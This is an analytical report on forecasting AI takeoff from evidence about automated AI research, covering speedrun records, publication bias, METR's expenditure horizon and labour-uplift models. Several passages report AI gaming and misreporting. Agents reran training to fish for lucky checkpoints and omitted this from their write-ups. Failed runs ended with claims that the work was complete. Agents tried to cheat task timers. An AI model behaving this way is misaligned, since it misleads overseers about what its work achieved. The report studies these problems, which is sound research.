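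The next table gives the approximate numbers for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, if record sizes vary as much as Erdil and Sevilla found.

| What doubles | If the old rate is well known | If the old rate comes from an equally limited sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records per month | 18 new records | 18 old and 36 new |
| Typical size of a record | 13 new records | 26 old and 26 new |

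Records tend to come in bunches because contributors respond to one another's ideas, so both tests require more records than they would if records arrived independently. The four speedrun records that agents shared credit for by April 2026 are far too few for either test.

The speedrun's recent history shows why a forecaster should look at both how many records are set and how much each one cuts the time. From January 2025 to April 2026, the time fell by about 5.5% a month. Continuing that trend from 81.2 seconds in late May 2026 gives about 61 seconds by the end of October, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 75. The actual record was 6.7 seconds. Nobody fixed late May as the break date in advance, but the miss is too large for that to explain. Before the last two records, though, the time was about 68 seconds, well within the range. The whole break comes from those two unusually large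 improvements, so it shows that sudden progress is possible in this contest but not that its steady pace has increased.

The forecaster should then draw the same plot against cumulative attempts or hours of work instead of the date. Together, the two plots help explain a change.

| Progress per month | Progress per attempt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Unchanged | Contestants are making more attempts |
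| Faster | Faster | Attempts have become more productive |
| Unchanged | Slower | More attempts are offsetting harder problems |

All three patterns could occur while agents set many records. More attempts of the same quality can speed up research for as long as the budget for them keeps growing. If attempts also become more productive, progress can accelerate on a fixed budget, which is closer to what a fast takeoff requires. METR's rough estimates suggest that human contributors needed about the same number of hours for each 1% gain as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. The second plot is often impossible to draw for agents because most teams do not disclose how many attempts failed.

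## Which results get published and which do not

Forecasters mostly see the automated research results that someone chose to publish. Positive findings are published more often than negative ones, which makes effects look larger and more reliable than they are. Scientists call this *publication bias*. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, which succeeded for only 11. Automated AI research has publication bias too, but AI companies also keep some of their best results to themselves, which has the opposite effect.

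### How failures drop out of view

Most failed runs are never made public. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to hard optimisation problems are "biased towards successes". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. This bias is easy to produce because writing another paper costs little and reviewing is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted ones. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

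Teams also tend to choose tasks on which automated search works, and the choice can greatly affect a model's results. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record on the speedrun's optimizer track. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave the same model 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Fable 5 made no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the gain from a recent human paper, after an adjustment for its slower training.

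Kirgis and colleagues relied even less on automatic scoring. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days for each, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These tests cover only three research questions between them, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Even so, someone who followed only speedruns and kernels would have a much more favorable view of what agents can do.

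Companies have commercial reasons to publicise successes, especially while they are raising money. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that reports a company's tests of a model. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how much Sol helped or how many similar attempts failed.

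Leaderboards add another filter because they accept only improvements. An agent that works for a month and narrowly misses the record gets no entry, and neither does one that matches the record at a tenth of the cost.

### What selection does to an update

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a certain discovery on each try if takeoff will be slow, and 5% if it will be fast. A team that would report the result either way tries once and succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 5/2 = 2.5, so a forecaster who gave fast takeoff a 25% chance should now give it 45%.

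Now suppose that the team made 100 independent tries and would have announced any success. The forecaster has learned only that at least one try worked, so the ratio is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 0.994 / 0.867 = 1.15

Her 25% should rise to only about 28%. The announcement might read exactly the same in both cases.

| Tries | Chance of an announcement if slow | Chance of an announcement if fast | Likelihood ratio |
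|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 1.15 |
| 300 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

Usually she doesn't know the number of tries. If one try and 100 tries seemed equally likely beforehand, the ratio is (0.05 + 0.994) / (0.02 + 0.867), or about 1.18. This is much closer to the 1.15 for 100 tries than to the 2.5 for one try, because a team that makes 100 tries is much more likely to have something to announce. The announcement is therefore evidence that there were many tries.

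If the team discloses all 100 tries and s of them succeeded, the ratio becomes

(0.05 / 0.02)^s × (0.95 / 0.98)^(100 − s)

| Successes in 100 disclosed tries | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 63% |

A single success in 100 tries is therefore strong evidence for slow takeoff, although the same success reported without the 99 failures would have moved the forecaster slightly toward fast takeoff. But real tries are rarely independent. If all 100 share the same faulty code, for example, she learns little more from them than from one try.

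### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

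Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies had error margins of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above their average. Reporting only the best score hides this inflation, known as the winner's curse. Real differences between the versions would widen the gap. The paper also simulates the effect, but it gives two incompatible sizes, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, so the live test is the better guide.

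Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. Chatbot Arena also measures how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with research ability. But a team with a research agent can discard its bad runs even more easily, since it doesn't need permission from whoever runs a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

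### When agents select their own results

Some selection happens before any person sees the results. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with Epoch AI's task, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which would reduce the time the agent saves.

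Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers that nine agents wrote for a benchmark of open scientific problems. A language model checked the papers' integrity and passed only 21, though a different checker passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. The researchers also traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. An auditor who checked only that a reported number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

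The benchmark also required agents to submit supporting records, such as training logs for each random seed and an account of the work they had attempted. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that 128 of the 135 submissions did not meet these requirements. When records are missing, it is hard to tell how many attempts were made before a result was obtained. An agent's own summary may not help either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

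Agents do not always select results in their own favour. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when experiments went badly, and a review of the logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The difference may be that those agents were writing papers for reviewers, while Epoch AI's agents were trying to beat a baseline. Agents in speedruns and kernel benchmarks also have a number to beat, so Epoch AI's experience is probably the better guide to how they behave.

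### What companies keep to themselves

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. These releases are unlikely to be a fair sample. A company loses almost nothing by publishing a speedrun record, which has little commercial value, but a method that makes frontier training 5% cheaper would be worth a great deal to its competitors. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders usually test models that are no longer the strongest. Even when Anthropic let METR assess its research in autumn 2026, it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

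Secrecy could increase as AI improves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) argues that companies have stronger reasons to break their transparency promises when their models are more capable. Delaying a release to meet those promises would cost more revenue, and disclosing dangerous abilities could damage a company's reputation.

Because of this secrecy, the absence of a public breakthrough is weak evidence for slow takeoff. In the example of 100 tries, if the team were certain to announce a success, its silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.006 / 0.133, or about 0.045, which is strong evidence for slow takeoff. If the team would announce a success only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.99, and its silence is almost no evidence either way.

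Secrecy can even reverse what an announcement is evidence for. Suppose the team publishes 10% of its successes if takeoff will be slow but only 5% if it will be fast, because fast takeoff makes the results more valuable. The ratio for an announcement falls from 1.15 to 0.57, so a published success would be evidence for slow takeoff. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their publishing habits differ in this way.

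Secrecy can also make AI look stronger than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR notes that if they do, agents' results on the speedrun would overstate what they can do on other research problems.

Selective publication exaggerates how often agents succeed and on how many kinds of problem, while secrecy mostly hides how good the best systems are, so the two distortions do not cancel out. A public success is therefore weaker evidence for fast takeoff than it first appears, and the lack of a public breakthrough is weaker evidence for slow takeoff. Selective publication is much better documented, and it is probably the larger distortion for narrow wins. Secrecy matters more for judging how far takeoff has already gone. A six-month lag between internal and public results is a small part of a ten-year takeoff but half of a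 one-year takeoff. A constant lag would not change the measured rate of progress, but a growing lag would make progress look slower than it is.

### Prime Intellect's comparison of 18 models

In August 2026 Prime Intellect published a much fuller account of automated research than most companies provide. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe (3,290 steps) and the best human claim (2,600).

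| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

An announcement about Fable 5 alone would have been accurate but unrepresentative, because the median model closed only about 25% of the gap. Fable 5 ran the longest, but it also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments, or equal amounts of generated text.

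The lack of any fundamentally new method is informative because Prime Intellect disclosed the number of runs. If each of the 153 runs had an independent 2% chance of producing such a method, the chance that none would do so is less than 5%. This suggests that the average chance per run was below about 2%, but many runs used weaker models or ended early, so the chance for Fable 5 over nine days could be higher. Prime Intellect is unsure whether the lack of novelty reflects the models or the contest. *Beyond Final Scores*, another evaluation of research agents, likewise found that the agents' strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

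The failed experiments are informative too. Nearly all the models thought of similar ideas, but the weaker ones abandoned a whole family of them after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea didn't work. The stronger models retested borderline results and returned to old failures after the recipe had changed. One late retest saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. On the threshold view, judgement about experiments is a likely candidate for the missing ability, so these differences may be better evidence about takeoff than the 81.7% figure.

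Prime Intellect's comparison still involves some selection, because the task is scored automatically and most models' results come from their most promising run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts are enough to pick out a good result, but ranking systems takes tens of runs. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what Fable 5 can achieve, but much weaker evidence of how models with similar scores rank. The records of the runs are public, so outsiders can also examine the discarded ones.

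### What a report should disclose

Five kinds of information would let a forecaster correct for most of this selection.

| Disclosure | What it should include | What a forecaster can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | Every run and variant, including abandoned ones | How easily luck could explain the best result |
| Compute | GPU time and model use for the whole project | What a success costs once failures are included |
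| Human input | Who chose the problem, supplied ideas and intervened | How much of the work the AI did |
| Failures | The result of each unsuccessful try and why it ended | The success rate, and whether it is rising or falling |
| Tasks attempted | Every problem the team tried, including those without progress | How far the success is likely to extend |

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) illustrates the value of disclosing failures. Its agent worked on an image-recognition task, and four of its first six hypotheses improved the model. It later tested many more, with a low success rate and gains close to zero. A list of accepted changes alone would have hidden this decline. Publishing the code is not enough either, because according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), released files do not by themselves reveal variation between random seeds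 or unreported tuning.

These disclosures are more credible if a team commits to them before it knows the results. In one project in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the rules required the final evaluation to keep negative results and forbade dropping failed seeds. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), Ning, Zhong and colleagues propose that teams also register the model, the information it may use and its budget. Comparable control agents then try to reach the same result from the same starting information, without seeing the original run's measurements. In tests on two datasets, the control agents failed in all 96 attempts. If their true success rate were 4.7%, that would happen only about 1% of the time. For a speedrun record, such control attempts could help show whether the agent's experiments led to the improvement or the model could have produced it from what it already knew.

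## Pricing an AI result in human effort

Even after correcting for luck and selective publication, a forecaster needs a way to judge whether a 2% gain is large. One measure is how much people would have had to spend to achieve it. In July 2026, METR used this idea to define the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget, and people do better above it.

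METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. It first estimated that people need about $2,500 of working time to cut the record by another 1%. It then ran agents from a recent record and plotted each agent's confirmed gain against its total spending on the language model and GPU time. The agents' curves tended to flatten while the human line rose at a constant rate, so the two crossed. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300. People would have needed the same sum for the same gain, so its horizon was $3,300.

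### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice would not necessarily double the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones, so once the low apples are gone, a second robot of the same height has nothing to pick.

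In their model, agents can find only a share q of the possible improvements, while people can eventually find all of them. The share still undiscovered is

share left = q × e^(−a − h) + (1 − q) × e^(−h)

Here a is the spending on agents multiplied by the rate at which they find improvements, and h is the same for people. The first term covers improvements within the agents' reach, and the second covers those that only people can find. Taking out the common factor gives

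share left = e^(−h) × (1 − q + q × e^(−a))

The bracketed term depends only on the agents' work and never falls below 1 − q. An agent's percentage contribution therefore doesn't depend on how much people have already done, but it shrinks quickly if other agents have already worked on the problem.

In a hypothetical example, agents can find a tenth of the improvements. People find 1% of the remaining improvements for each $1,000 spent, and agents find the ones they can reach 50 times as fast.

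| Spending | Share found by people alone | Share found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 4% |
| $3,400 | 3% | 8% |
| $10,500 | 10% | 10% |
| $21,000 | 19% | 10% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $10,500, but a sensible company would switch to people after spending about $3,400, because from then on another dollar buys more progress from a person than from an agent. The first $3,400 spent on agents buys work that would have cost about $8,500 in human labour, saving the company about $5,100. METR calls this the *cost saving* and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to estimate.

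The apple-picking model also matters for takeoff because each new generation of agents produces a single jump, after which people carry on at their old percentage rate. Frequent releases could make a series of these jumps look like smooth progress. Economists usually assume instead that AI either makes researchers more productive or adds to their number, and in both cases better AI brings a lasting increase in the pace of research.

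The jumps could also grow if each generation of agents helps improve the next and many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty therefore regard the density of these slightly harder improvements as the deciding factor. A curve that flattens today does not rule out a fast takeoff, because the next generation may find improvements that current agents cannot.

The model assumes that improvements are independent, so that finding one does not help with finding another. This already looks doubtful for the strongest agents. In Prime Intellect's August 2026 runs, Fable 5 stopped finding gains from single changes and began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. An agent that does this well can find further improvements without a new AI model.

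### What people spend on a 1% gain

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two speedrun contributors who had together set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They gave details for six records.

| Record | Gain | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
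| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The hours of human effort per 1% improvement vary about 14-fold between records, so the average is a poor guide to any single record. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours looking for a promising hypothesis.

METR also had a language model, Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For the six records in the table, the contributors' own total was 1.58 times the model's total, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gives 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The whole contest up to April 2026 comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

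The correction is based on only six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone would put the price anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900. The model was also unreliable on individual records. It estimated about seven hours for record 46, which took its contributor 40 hours, mostly spent on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

The true price is probably higher than $2,500. METR did not count roughly 500 additional hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of that contributor's 18 records, and a similar addition to the records in the table would raise the price to about $4,800 per 1%. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contributors used. This matters most for the first 18 records, when contributors were mainly borrowing published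 ideas and 1% cost them only about $200.

After that, the human effort needed for a given speedup was surprisingly stable, hardly changing while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, β describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Constant effort during a doubling of speed implies a β close to zero. If that were true of AI research in general, returns to research would be very high and a software explosion much more likely. METR doubts the stability would last over a wider range. The contributors said ideas were getting scarcer but their own tools and intuition were improving, so people's growing skill may have offset the harder problems.

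### What the agents achieved

METR started six AI models from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had 32 H100 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the final loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed no gain when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a confirmed gain of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. At METR's price for human effort, $10,000 of work by people would have produced a gain of about 4%, so both agents were poor value over a full run.

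The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the shared code. Those ideas accounted for a smaller share of the speedup, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading training data, which saved about 0.4%. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the final stage, where the model trains on longer text. The maintainer rejected another of its changes, worth about 0.55%, which kept training past the end of the schedule until the loss reached the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely than human contributions to help with other models.

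In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty guessed that agents could advance a well-optimised problem by about a week of professional work, or about a month by their looser estimate. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to only 22 hours of work at $150 an hour. The comparison is rough, because much of the agent's budget went on GPUs and record 78 included some work by earlier agents.

### How the horizon depends on the human price

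METR recalculated the two best horizons with a lower and a higher figure for the human effort needed per unit of gain. Dividing each horizon by the matching figure gives the gain at which the curves cross.

| Human price of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at crossing | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
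| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

At human prices between $2,500 and $10,000, the gain at the crossing barely changes, because the agents had already achieved nearly all the gain they were going to, and the horizon simply grows with the price. At $1,000, people are cheaper almost from the start, and Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times smaller than at $2,500. A forecaster who quotes a horizon should therefore include the human price. The gain at which an agent levels off is a more robust measure, since it does not depend on what people cost.

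METR thinks its setup was inefficient. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000–9,000 of a full budget. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a cheaper setup would hardly change the horizon. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% at no cost, people could have matched it for $3,750, so its horizon could not have exceeded that. The cost saving would have grown much more. When an agent's curve flattens early, the horizon mainly reflects how far the agent can get and depends very little on how much it spends to get there.

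### Pricing other records

The same exchange rate, $2,500 or 16 hours per 1%, gives a rough human equivalent for other results on the speedrun's main track. Recursive's system saved 2.2 seconds out of 79.7, or 2.76%, which comes to about $6,900 or 44 hours.

| Result | Gain | Human cost | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four records credited jointly to agents and people | 3.8% | $9,500 | 61 hours |
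| Recursive's system | 2.8% | $6,900 | 44 hours |
| Opus 4.8, confirmed gain | 1.5% | $3,750 | 24 hours |
| Opus 4.8, mergeable part | 0.9% | $2,250 | 14 hours |
| GPT-5.5, confirmed gain | 1.0% | $2,500 | 16 hours |
| GPT-5.5, mergeable part | 0.5% | $1,250 | 8 hours |

These are the costs of having people do the agents' work, not what the agents' owners spent. To find a horizon for Recursive's system, a forecaster would also need its gain at each level of spending. But the table suggests that a result a company can announce as state of the art may be worth about one week of a skilled person's time.

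The exchange rate fails for very large improvements. Brunborg's October record cut the time by 83%, equivalent to nearly 180 successive cuts of 1%. At 16 hours each, those cuts would take about 2,800 hours, far more than METR's estimate for the contest's first two years. The record came from one good idea about unused processors, which almost certainly took much less time. METR warns that its method works best where progress is fairly smooth, and the speedrun's progress no longer fit that description by late 2026.

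A forecaster also can't apply the rate of $2,500 per 1% to the optimizer track, where Prime Intellect's agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%, in May 2026. The rate is for cuts in seconds, which people can achieve partly with faster code, whereas the optimizer track counts only steps. Nobody has estimated how many hours people spend there per 1%, and the price of the 2% cut could be several times higher or lower than the $5,000 the rate implies.

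### Prior knowledge and human partners

An agent that remembers later records can appear to discover them. METR saw this when it started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had added two records later. METR excluded these runs from its results. None of the models it tested could describe any record after number 78, so the gains in the main experiment were probably real discoveries.

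Training on the contest itself could still have inflated the results. Earlier agents' work has the opposite effect. It removes some of the easy improvements, so a new agent's horizon looks shorter than it would on a problem only people had worked on.

METR's largest omission is people working with AI, which is how most researchers use these systems. If people choose well when to use an agent, the two together should do better than either alone, although METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI than without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a first attempt to measure such teams. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

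At $150 an hour, the newer model saved about $540 of labour on this one task. The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. It suggests that a model's value to a researcher can rise quickly even while its gains when working alone remain small. This may be one reason METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a larger effect than the July experiment.

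### If the curves stopped crossing

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. In the invented orchard, the horizon is $10,500 when agents can find a tenth of the improvements, about $69,000 when they can find half, and about $460,000 when they can find 99%. If they can find all of them and still work faster per dollar, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. Forecasters could then measure how much agents must spend for a 1% gain, as METR did for people.

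If the curves stopped crossing across all of frontier AI research, METR says, that would satisfy many definitions of automated AI research, including Cotra's parity milestone. It would mean much less if it happened on only one contest. It would also be hard to observe directly, because a run with a $10,000 budget can only establish that the horizon is above $10,000. The crossing point would move beyond what anyone was willing to spend on a test long before the curves stopped crossing.

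The July results can't be used to tell how fast the horizon is growing, because it went from zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to a few thousand dollars for models released within a year of them, and a rise from zero has no doubling time. The experiment did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its short research updates, had no newer expenditure-horizon experiment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and matches its predecessor's performance in 26% fewer steps. That efficiency would make its work cheaper, but the horizon would lengthen substantially only if Opus 5 also found improvements that Opus 4.8 could not.

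The best evidence on this comes from Prime Intellect's optimizer runs. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first 24 hours and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its progress slowed sharply but did not stop. Its best result was far better than Opus 4.8's 3,018 steps, though Opus 4.8 ran for only three days. Fable 5 therefore seems able to get further than Opus 4.8. But it never matched the best human claim, so its run does not show how much it could add to the best human work, the quantity METR measured in July.

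## From a gain on one task to the pace of AI research

Measuring a gain in terms of human effort shows how large an AI contribution is, but takeoff speed depends on how much such contributions change the overall pace of AI progress. A gain on one task affects that pace indirectly. When AI speeds up a research task, it raises *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Researchers then sooner find *compute multipliers*, which are algorithmic improvements expressed as the factor by which they reduce the training compute needed. Those multipliers combine with growing training compute to produce more capable models.

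A gain on one task shrinks at every step between that task and the overall pace of AI research. Suppose AI lets researchers write code ten times as fast, coding takes half their time, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and better algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

| Stage | Speed-up | Why it is smaller than the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10x | |
| Researchers' work as a whole | 3.2x | Half their time goes on other tasks |
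| Discovery of compute multipliers | 1.8x | They have no more chips for experiments |
| Growth in AI capabilities | 1.5x | A third of growth comes from larger training runs |

The second and third rows are each the square root of the row above, and the last is a weighted average of 1.8 and 1. Researchers dispute all three assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

### From faster tasks to labour uplift

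Claims about productivity often mix up several quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from an AI safety research organisation, separates four:

- *Serial uplift* is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything, to achieve as much without AI.
- *Parallel uplift* is how many times larger the staff would have to be.
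- *Current-work speed-up* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- *Share of work done by AI* covers figures such as the fraction of code that AI writes.

A serial uplift of ten is worth much more than ten times the staff, because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. Current-work speed-up tends to overstate the benefit, because people take on tasks they would never have done by hand. "Labour uplift" below means serial uplift.

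Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to infer it from one statistic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His simplest model is

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

where b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He sets b at 0.5 and assumes that AI gives no help with other work. Eight times the code then means 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research output.

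The result should depend on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. In fact it barely does.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers would spend less time coding and more on other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding 23 times as fast. At a high elasticity, they would code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same output. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

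The estimate is far more sensitive to b, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, which he keeps at 0.5 though he is unsure of it. The simple model gives an uplift of 2 if that share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Other objections concern the length and value of the code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and lowers the uplift to about 2. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, objected to relying so heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only about 2.7-fold, which implies an uplift of 1.6.

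Readers of the note added that much of the new code may go into products rather than research, and that employees may write more code because it is easy to count. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and infers that the extra code must be valuable. One reader argued that someone who doubts the code's value could instead infer that researchers divide their time badly.

There are also reasons for a higher estimate. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic staff reported about a fourfold gain that spring, while Redwood Research guessed 1.55 and thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The statistic on merged code makes an uplift near 1 hard to believe, but it is consistent with both 1.6 and 3.

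### From labour to discoveries

How much faster discoveries arrive depends on the *production function*, the formula for how much research a given amount of labour and experiment compute yields. The earlier bottleneck example, with exponents of two thirds and one third, used the most common one, called Cobb-Douglas:

research = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If a is 0.5, increasing labour tenfold with fixed compute speeds up discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Each further doubling of labour speeds it up by another 41%.

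Nobody knows the exponent a very precisely. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If a is one third, the tenfold uplift speeds up discovery only 2.2 times. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean a speedup of 2 to 5 times.

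Cobb-Douglas may also be the wrong shape. The more general function, with an elasticity of substitution σ between labour and compute, is

research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1, and Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents is the special case in which σ is 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Discovery with tenfold labour | Discovery with unlimited labour |
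|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2x | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 5.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and found that the companies bought far more research compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.

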